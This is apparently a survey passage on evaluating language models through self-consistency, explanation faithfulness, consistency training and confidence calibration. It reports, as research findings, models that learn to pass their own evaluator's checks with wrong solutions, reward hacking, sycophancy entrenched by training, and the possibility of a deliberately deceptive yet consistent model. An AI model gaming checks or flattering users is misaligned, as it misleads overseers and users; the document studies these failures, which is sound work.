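Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They pair claims so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts only the false claim does not contradict itself, so this method can't distinguish its error from a correct judgment. Across 15 open models, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

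Wrong answers also match more often than they would by chance. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two different models both got a HELM benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two wrong answers from a single model probably match even more often.

The usual chance correction does not solve this problem, because it removes the effect of guessing but not the effect of accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a different correction for comparing people with image-recognition programs. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and compares this with the rate that their accuracies alone would produce:

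expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of questions even if their errors were independent. Using this expected rate as the chance agreement in the usual correction formula gives a score called κ. An evaluator with an outside answer key could use κ to check whether a model's explanations and later answers fail on the same questions. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that κ can't be high when the two accuracies differ much. For accuracies of 95% and 80%, it can't exceed 0.35.

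### Other causes of low and high scores

Much else can raise or lower a consistency score, and most of it has little to do with what the model knows. An evaluator can test for each cause separately:

| Cause | Effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is wrong or leaves out something important | Lowers it | Have experts check a sample of explanations |
| The question is flawed or has several defensible answers | Lowers it | Have people answer a sample with the explanation in view, and drop questions on which they disagree |
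| The answer key is wrong | Lowers it if the later answer is right | Compare the key with an outside one |
| The model's answers vary at random | Lowers it | Ask the same question several times and use the rate of agreement as a baseline |
| The answer format is difficult, or the scoring program misses equivalent answers | Lowers it | Allow one right option per question, and check a sample of mismatches by hand |
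| The model wrote easy questions | Raises it | Give the model questions that other models wrote |
| The options contain clues | Raises it | Show the options without the question and see whether the model still beats chance |
| The model tends to agree | Raises it when "yes" is the consistent reply | Make "no" the consistent reply to half of the questions |
| The explanation is so vague that it fits any answer | Raises it | Check whether a reader could predict the answer from the explanation |
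| The model repeats its errors | Raises it | Compare both answers with an outside key |

Even after these checks, a low score can mean either that the model lacks some of the knowledge or that it can't apply what it has. Supplying the relevant facts, as Kim and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two.

Having a second model check the answers can catch errors peculiar to the first model, but it misses errors that the two share. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that many errors are peculiar to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But choosing a model from another family did not reliably help in experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to read models' judgments from their internal states. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had less correlated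 errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as whether the two came from different families.

### Whether consistent answers are more often right

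Many methods assume that consistent answers are more likely to be right. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) made this assumption testable in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. The most practical version of their hypothesis is that a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more, on average, than a wrong answer does. They tested it on eight datasets for question answering, text summarisation and writing database queries, and found that it often held. But an average over a dataset can hide questions on which the most common answer is wrong, so they also measured how often the hypothesis held for individual questions.

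An earlier study asked whether models are more likely to answer a question correctly if they know related facts. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, started from multiple-choice questions about common sense and looked up related facts in ConceptNet, a database of concepts and the relations between them. A program turned each fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether books are used for school. The right answer was always yes, which favoured models that said yes to everything, so the researchers paired each fact with a false one. A model's background score for a question was

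(share of true facts accepted + share of false facts rejected) / 2

A model that always said yes would therefore score 0.5.

Sahu and colleagues then ranked the questions by background score and used average precision to measure how well this ranking predicted which ones the model would answer correctly. For each question the model got right, average precision takes the share of right answers among all questions ranked at least as high, and then averages these shares. They call the result conceptual consistency. It generally rose with model size, although OPT-66B did no better than OPT-30B.

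The rise is hard to interpret because average precision depends on accuracy. If the background scores were unrelated to the answers, a model that got 30% of the questions right would have an average precision of about 0.3, and one that got 60% right about 0.6. The larger models answered more questions correctly, so their conceptual consistency would have risen anyway. AUROC avoids this problem because a ranking unrelated to the answers scores 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy.

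Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran a more informative test on newer models. Each model searched a small set of documents to answer 200 questions, and did so ten times per question. Mehta counted how many different sequences of searches and other actions it used. A question counted as consistent if the model used at most two sequences and as inconsistent if it used at least four:

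| Model | Accuracy, consistent | Accuracy, inconsistent | Gap in points | Gap on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Every model answered more accurately on questions where it was consistent, but much of the gap came from difficulty. On hard questions, models vary more in their behaviour and make more errors. Among easy questions, which the four models together answered correctly more than 80% of the time, the gap shrank for every model and vanished for Claude. This comparison may understate the link between consistency and accuracy, because the measure of difficulty included the tested model's own results.

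On hard questions, the pattern initially seemed to reverse for three of the four models. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of those answers wrong. But about 30% of the answers marked wrong were right and differed from the expected answer only in form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With a more tolerant scoring rule, consistent answers were again at least as accurate as inconsistent ones for every model. An evaluator who finds a surprising number of consistent errors should therefore check the scoring first.

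Most of those errors were real, however, and consistency is worst at finding errors in the most consistent models. Of Claude's wrong answers, 61% were on consistent questions, compared with 25% of Llama's. *Too Consistent to Detect* found a similar trend with size in older Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of errors they repeated every time stayed about the same or rose slightly. These repeated errors can therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as a model improves.

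Semantic entropy does not reliably detect self-consistent errors. In the same study, it distinguished right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with only 0.36 to 0.54. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the wording of a right answer sometimes varies enough to raise the entropy, while a self-consistent error by definition keeps the same meaning.

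Across models, the link between consistency and correctness is weaker still. Models' scores on self-written quizzes correlated modestly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, and Mancoridis and Hitzig found that in medicine, more consistent models repeated more known mistakes. Within a model, consistency is some evidence that an answer is right, especially when the questions vary in difficulty, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two models knows more.

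### What repeated errors reveal

Repeated errors make consistency less useful for finding mistakes, but they can be good evidence of what a model believes. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) made this argument in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, a study of GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They had the model paraphrase questions or translate them from English into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then answer both versions. They call agreement between the answers multisense consistency, after the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between the sense of an expression and what it refers to. "Morning star" and "evening star", for example, differ in sense but both refer to Venus.

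A model that gives the right answer in English and in German may have learned it separately from texts in each language, without connecting the two. It is less likely to have learned the same wrong answer separately in each language, because texts in both would have to contain the same error. So if a model says in both languages that Morocco's capital is Marrakesh instead of Rabat, the two answers probably come from a single belief.

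Under the simple model of agreement, this difference can be large. Suppose the language model is right 80% of the time in each language and two wrong answers coincide a third of the time. If both answers came from one belief, they would always match. If the model had learned them separately, the German answer would match a right English answer 80% of the time and a wrong one 0.20 × 1/3 = 6.7% of the time. A match on a right answer is therefore 1.25 times as likely under a single belief as under separate learning, while a match on a wrong answer is 15 times as likely.

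The ratio depends heavily on c. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the ratio falls from 15 to 5. Some errors are also common in many languages, and a model might name Marrakesh both times because it is a famous Moroccan city. Repeated errors are most revealing when they are specific and unusual.

GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. The difference was larger across languages and paraphrases than when Ohmer and colleagues asked the same English question twice, so random guessing does not fully explain it. They conclude that the model had learned many of its right answers separately for each form of the question. The model also did comparatively better when the language matched the subject. For example, its accuracy on the birth years of Dutch writers was almost 4% higher in Dutch than its average across the languages.

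The same reasoning applies when a later answer repeats a mistake from the explanation, as with the half-life misconception. If explanations and later answers were each 80% accurate and their errors were independent, they would match on a wrong answer for only 1.3% of questions. A much higher rate suggests that they have a common source. Measuring this rate requires an outside answer key, because a consistency score counts right and wrong matches alike.

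### Whether agreement can measure faithfulness

Even if two answers have a common source, this does not prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that comparing outputs cannot prove this. The usual tests only change the input and check whether the new output fits the explanation. A model could produce its answers and explanations in different ways, perhaps with different parameters, and still make them match. In an extreme case, a model could be deliberately deceptive and still give consistent outputs. Conversely, a model could use the same parameters for two answers that contradict each other.

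Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests meant to measure faithfulness on 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely even for the same models and data. If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should agree better than that, although each might capture a different part of it. Parcalabescu and Frank then developed CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two. CC-SHAP is closer to the model's internal workings than the earlier tests, but they still describe it as a measure of self-consistency.

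*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses consistency checks to measure faithfulness. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree. The researchers asked it to edit the CV so that it would accept the applicant, and it changed the degree to computer science. In a new session, it accepted the edited CV. The researchers count this edit as a faithful explanation because the model correctly identified a change that would reverse its decision.

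The two sides interpret test results in almost opposite ways. For Parcalabescu and Frank, an explanation that fails is unfaithful, while one that passes may or may not be faithful. Madsen and colleagues consider a failure less informative than a pass, since the model might have explained itself correctly if asked in other words. They can treat a pass as success because they test a narrower claim. The CV example shows that changing the degree changed the decision, but not that the degree was the only reason or that the model weighed it the way a reader would imagine. The narrower claim may be enough for predicting what a model will do, which is the standard Mayne and colleagues propose.

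A model can pass even this kind of test because of an earlier mistake. If it misreads a favourable film review as unfavourable and is then asked to make the review unfavourable, it could return the text unchanged and pass. To prevent this, Madsen and colleagues kept only the cases that the model had classified correctly. Their results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2's most faithful explanations were edits that reversed the verdict, while Mistral's were lists of important words.

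Giving the same answer every time is an even less direct sign of a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical decisions and found that more consistent answers tended to have less faithful explanations. The rank correlation was −0.47 overall and negative for each model. The measure may account for part of this, because an answer that rarely changes may also stay the same when the symptoms cited in the explanation are changed. The study also found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9% on average.

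### The objection from random variation

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, raises the more practical objection that tests of faithfulness usually rest on two unsafe assumptions. The first is that a model gives the same answer only if it reasons in the same way, and the second is that it treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar. Neither is safe when a model's answers vary between runs or change because a comma is missing. A mismatch between an explanation and a later answer may therefore show only that the model's outputs are unstable.

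Tests that delete parts of the input can also mislead, because a model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still classify a text as positive or negative after all the words that express an opinion are removed. The paper recommends that evaluators not treat a single run as conclusive, and that they measure sensitivity to wording separately. It also argues that explanations should be both faithful and helpful to people making decisions.

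Consistency scores are still useful when a model's answers vary randomly, but the variation lowers what counts as a high score. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each question 90% of the time. On average, two runs will match on at least 81% of questions (0.9²), and on at most 82%, if the model has only one alternative answer to each question. For this model, a score of 0.78 is close to the maximum. Adding questions makes the score more precise but does not remove this effect, because random variation lowers the expected score.

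A consistency score should be compared with how often the model gives the same answer when the question is simply repeated. When Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Olympic downhill skiing twice, 88.9% of the answers matched. When they paraphrased the questions, only 61.5% matched, so most of the inconsistency came from the change in wording. They also checked that errors in the model's paraphrases and translations did not cause the inconsistency. Native speakers judged the instructions largely correct, and replacing the model's translations of the test material with reference translations made the model less consistent in six of seven comparisons.

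An evaluator judging individual answers should first rerun the cases where the verdict disagreed with the original request. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's experiments, those verdicts varied more between runs than verdicts that agreed with the request.

### When models learn to agree with themselves

Developers increasingly use consistency as a training goal as well as a measure. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*. Some faults, such as a model's habit of changing its answer to suit the user's opinion, are invisible in a single response. Training that rewards each response separately may therefore miss them, while training on pairs of responses can penalise them directly. But *Position* also says developers should combine consistency with an ordinary training goal based on real data or outside rewards, because a model can otherwise become consistent in trivial ways.

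A simple way to train for consistency is to have a model answer a question many times and reward the answers that match the majority. Suppose it gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Its consistency score, the probability that two of its answers match, is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training makes the more common answer more frequent until the model always gives it. The consistency score then reaches 1.00, whether accuracy has risen from 60% to 100% because that answer is right or fallen from 40% to 0 because the other one is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

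The method can work well at first, because the majority answer is often right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small mathematics model, with 32 solutions per problem. The model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. On one set of training problems, however, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps. Agreement jumped around the time accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

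Other experiments had similar results. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model that learned from agreement on ten-option questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. Such a model would get a perfect Answer Consistency Score. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model's reasoning stayed largely intact, but the model learned to insert the same wrong final answer every time.

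Rewarding a model for passing its own checks carries the same risk. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write wrong solutions that passed its evaluator's checks, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy dropped. Including the true answers for 1% of the training questions prevented this drop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. FLORA and Self-CTRL also did not rely on agreement alone.

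Training a model for consistency can also strengthen its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to have particular faults and then applied seven methods that make models more consistent. Most of the methods tended to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. All seven tended to increase sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and each reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that appear only under some conditions and reinforces those that are already stable.

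Such training also deprives evaluators of evidence. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers on both claims of each pair, and these classifiers seldom accepted both. When they were wrong, they usually accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so a check for contradictions found few of their errors. If developers have trained a model to be consistent, a low score still indicates a problem, but a high score may show only that the training worked. To learn what such a model knows, an evaluator has to compare at least a sample of its answers with an outside answer key.

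## Comparison with confidence estimates and calibration

A consistency score describes how a model does on a set of questions. Someone who relies on a model usually wants to know how likely a single answer is to be right, which a confidence estimate expresses. Evaluators can get a confidence estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, a figure the model states, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

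### Measuring the quality of confidence estimates

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confidence to the other five, of which two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

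ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the ten answers, this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

| Answers | Squared difference for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Four right at 90% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
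| One wrong at 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Two right at 60% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Three wrong at 60% | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two are tied in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

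The measures can disagree. If the model gave 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would fall to 0, because 60% of them are right, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5. If it instead replaced 90% with 99% and 60% with 98%, its AUROC would stay at 0.71, although it would be badly overconfident. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that always states its true accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for 90%. A better Brier score can therefore mean only that the model answered more questions correctly.

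### Scores for topics and scores for answers

Suppose a model scores 0.85 on its own quiz about radioactive decay, and an evaluator uses 0.85 as the confidence of every answer on that topic. If 85% of the answers happen to be right, the ECE is 0. But the evaluator can't rank one answer above another, so the AUROC within the topic is 0.5. A user who wanted to double-check the most doubtful tenth of the answers would have to pick them at random.

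Pooling several topics can hide the fact that a topic-level score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic. Say a model gives 100 answers on each of two topics and gets 90 right on one and 60 on the other. If the evaluator uses each topic's accuracy as the confidence for every answer on that topic, the AUROC is 0.70 over all 200 answers but 0.5 within each topic. An evaluator who compares a topic score with a confidence estimate should therefore compute the AUROC separately for each topic.

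Converting confidence estimates into a topic score is easier than the reverse. If a model's confidences are well calibrated on a topic, their average is an estimate of its accuracy on that topic, so in principle they can serve as a topic score.

### The probability that an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two estimates that later research often uses. For one of them, P(True), the model first answers a question. The evaluator then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". This requires access to the model's word probabilities.

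The researchers tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, code and predicting the last word of a passage. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. It also improved when the prompt included several of the model's other answers alongside the one being evaluated. Adding solved examples to the prompt mostly improved calibration rather than ranking. The task was harder because the models tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

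The other estimate, P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, regardless of any particular answer. The researchers sampled many answers to each training question, recorded whether they were right, and trained an extra output layer to predict success from the question alone. After training on trivia, P(IK) still helped identify which maths, code and word-prediction questions the model could answer, but it was poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a helpful hint to the question.

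P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, but the effect was small, as was the advantage of a model's own explanations over substitutes in the predictability tests.

These models are long out of date, and P(True) can fail on newer ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence in its answers had an AUROC of 0.812, but its P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.507, which is close to guessing. The other four models stated average confidences of 95% to 99%, which left little room to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-4o mini, P(True) reached an AUROC of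 0.608. The paper advises against using either P(True) or stated confidence to decide when a model should decline to answer.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes the least effort of any method and works through any chat window. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

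| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Guessing and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, so its confidence did contain information about individual answers. But some of this information was about the type of question. The models usually stated about 25% confidence when a question was impossible for them to answer, such as the colour of a kiosk. Identifying impossible questions is easier than identifying wrong answers to ordinary questions on one subject.

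A model's calibration also depends on the questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* by Sánchez (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 97.9% confidence on a quiz about charts and got 97.1% of the answers right. On questions about financial documents, it averaged 98.5% confidence but got only 82.9% right. Its confidence hardly changed when its accuracy fell by 14 points, so the good match on the charts is weak evidence that it can recognise its mistakes. On the chart quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident (97.8% confidence, 84.3% right) and Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident (89.3% confidence, 97.1% right). Both tests were small, with 102 chart questions and 41 document questions that each model answered three times.

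*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude, so these two models' highest confidence estimates were fairly trustworthy on this task.

An evaluator can also infer confidence from what a model does. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models chose whether to answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate, to get as many right as possible. A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on. Most of the 11 models did this better than chance, but the correlation between choosing to answer and having answered correctly in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32. Even this correlation may overstate how well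 the models knew what they knew, because a model could use clues such as the length of the question.

The same report tested whether models can anticipate their own answers, which bears more directly on self-tests. A model was told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and was asked for a different one. A model that could reconstruct its earlier answer would avoid it. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the answer had been lost. But some may have done so by choosing more randomly, so this is only limited evidence that they could predict their own answers.

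### Whether longer reasoning harms calibration

Studies disagree about this, partly because they measure different things. The most careful comparison is *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* by Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025). They compared open models that reason at length with versions of the same models that don't. The reasoning versions did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, two versions of the GLM model differed as follows:

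| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without long reasoning | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| With long reasoning | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain most of the improvement. Yoon and colleagues also found that confidence became better calibrated as the reasoning went on, and that calibration worsened when they removed the steps in which a model considered alternatives or backtracked. The 36 comparisons may include duplicates, because the paper gives identical results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every test in its main tables.

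By contrast, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that models became more overconfident with greater reasoning effort, especially on questions they got wrong. On those questions, calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a set of wrong answers has an accuracy of zero, so its calibration error is the model's average confidence. The set also changes with effort. If more reasoning corrects the mistakes that the model was unsure about, the remaining mistakes will have higher average confidence even if the model's confidence in each one stays the same.

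Having a model look for flaws in its reasoning before giving a confidence figure improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Two other papers attribute overconfidence to longer reasoning, but their evidence is weaker. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue from a test of 47 trick questions that too much reasoning makes a small Llama model overconfident. Yet the model's reported ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as they allowed it more reasoning. Those figures also contradict the paper's other results, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is reported as above 0.25 at every reasoning length. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash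 more overconfident, but their task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports. A model can misjudge the scientists' confidence and still identify its own wrong answers.

In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Raising the effort from low to standard thus seems to help, but the benefit of raising it further is uncertain. An evaluator should test the model at the effort setting people will use.

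### Agreement among sampled answers

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Semantic entropy is a refined form of this method. The method needs no labels and can work without word probabilities, but each extra sample requires another call to the model.

Zhang and colleagues reported that when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered finance questions, 93% of the right answers were consistent across variants of the question, compared with 60% of the wrong ones. An evaluator that gave high confidence to consistent answers and low confidence to the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.66. A finer score, such as the share of matching answers, might do better, though not on errors that the model repeats every time.

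### Cycles of Thought

Sampled answers can agree for poor reasons, so Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, use explanations to estimate confidence in the answers to multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes several explanations in response to the question, five in the main experiments.
2. The model sees the question with each explanation and judges whether the explanation follows from it. The probability it assigns to "true" becomes the explanation's weight, ρ.
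3. The model sees the question and each explanation again and assigns a probability to every answer option.
4. The evaluator averages these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a higher ρ.

The confidence in an answer a to a question q is therefore

confidence(a) = Σ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ

where eₙ is the nth explanation. Suppose the question is what fraction of a radioactive sample remains after three half-lives. Two explanations halve the sample three times, have weights of 0.9 and 0.8, and lead the model to give "one eighth" a probability of 0.95. Another multiplies two by three, has a weight of 0.3, and leads to a probability of 0.05. The confidence in "one eighth" is

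(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.815

An unweighted average would give 0.65.

Becker and Soatto weight each explanation by the model's judgment of whether it follows from the question, because a model can write a bad explanation as fluently as a good one. When they had GPT-3.5 justify both right and wrong answers, the probability of the wording hardly distinguished the two groups. The weights did somewhat better, since only explanations of wrong answers often got very low weights.

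They tested the method on questions about common sense, popular misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. The table gives averages over the five subjects:

| Method | AUROC, GPT-3.5 | AUROC, GPT-4 | ECE, GPT-3.5 | ECE, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.671 | 0.266 | 0.144 |
| Five guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.304 | 0.144 |
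| Agreement among five reasoned answers | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.150 | 0.137 |
| Cycles of Thought | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.189 | 0.139 |

The method ranked GPT-4's answers clearly better than the alternatives did, but the gain for GPT-3.5 was small, and calibration was no better than with sampled answers for either model. GPT-4 was tested on 100 questions per subject. The published accuracies imply only about 93 wrong answers in total and eight in physics, so the figures for single subjects are imprecise. Both models are old, and the paper doesn't cover open-ended answers.

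The weighting may contribute little. In a comparison on GPT-3.5, the unweighted version averaged an AUROC of 0.805 and the full method 0.811. But the full method's AUROC for law in that comparison matches the one in the main results for a variant with a different, step-by-step prompt. With the standard version's figure for law, the full method averages 0.800, slightly below the unweighted version. Most of the benefit apparently came from reading the probabilities of all the options after each explanation.

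The order of explanation and answer mattered more. Explanations the model wrote before answering gave an average AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.766 for those it wrote afterwards. Hong and Roth likewise found that reasoning before an answer helped observers more than an explanation after it, at least for questions about a passage.

Unlike Explain-Query-Test, the method lets the model see its explanation when it answers, and it produces a confidence for each answer. But both methods can miss a misconception that appears in both the explanations and the answers. For example, a model with the half-life misconception could write five explanations that all lead to "nothing", which would put its confidence in that answer close to 100%.

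### Checking explanations against a source

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared two signs that an answer might be right. An explanation is consistent if it implies the model's answer, and factual if it agrees with the text the model was given. In one example, the text listed 24 volumes for one manga series and 64 for another. The model's explanation gave 64 as the number for the first series and its answer was "64", so the explanation was consistent but not factual.

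The table shows how often each sign correctly indicated whether the answer was right. Treating every answer as right would succeed as often as the figure in the second column:

| Model and task | Answers right | Explanation consistent with answer | Consistency indicates correctness | Factuality indicates correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, artificial stories | 54.8% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 89.6% |
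| InstructGPT, Wikipedia passages | 62.0% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| text-davinci-002, artificial stories | 81.6% | 96.4% | 82.8% | 95.8% |

Consistency added one to six points, while factuality added 14 to 35. Nearly all the explanations agreed with the answers, so agreement was of little use for identifying wrong answers. The models wrote each explanation together with its answer, which makes agreement easier to achieve than in a fresh conversation.

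To use factuality automatically, Ye and Durrett measured how much of an explanation's wording appears in the source. For each sentence of an explanation, they took the share of its words found in the best-matching paragraph. The score v for the whole explanation is that of its weakest sentence. If one sentence shares 90% of its words with a paragraph and another only 50%, v is 0.5. They then adjusted the model's original probabilities, p, with the formula

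adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of original probabilities followed by v, W and b are numbers learned from graded examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this adjustment raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5% with 128 graded examples, while an adjustment without v reached 65.4%. On the Wikipedia questions, the model answered only the questions it was most confident about, and its accuracy, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from 64.4% to 68.8%. On the artificial stories, where a program can check every explanation exactly, rejecting answers with false explanations and taking the model's next candidate raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

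The models are among the oldest in this field, and word overlap is a crude measure that can miss a single wrong number. The method also needs a text to check against, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model remembers would first have to find a reliable source for each explanation.

### Classifiers that read activations

Classifiers that read activations need access to the model's internals and labelled examples. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used only 50 examples. For each question, they recorded the activations when the model read the right answer and subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers. They averaged these differences to get a direction, then scored each new answer by how far its activations pointed that way.

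On five small open models, this reached an AUROC of 0.693 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's wording. That baseline is weak, because the models scored each answer without seeing the other options, and Kadavath and colleagues had found that seeing them is crucial for good calibration. A direction learned from science questions worked on some similar subjects but failed on questions about popular misconceptions. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its authors may since have become more sceptical.

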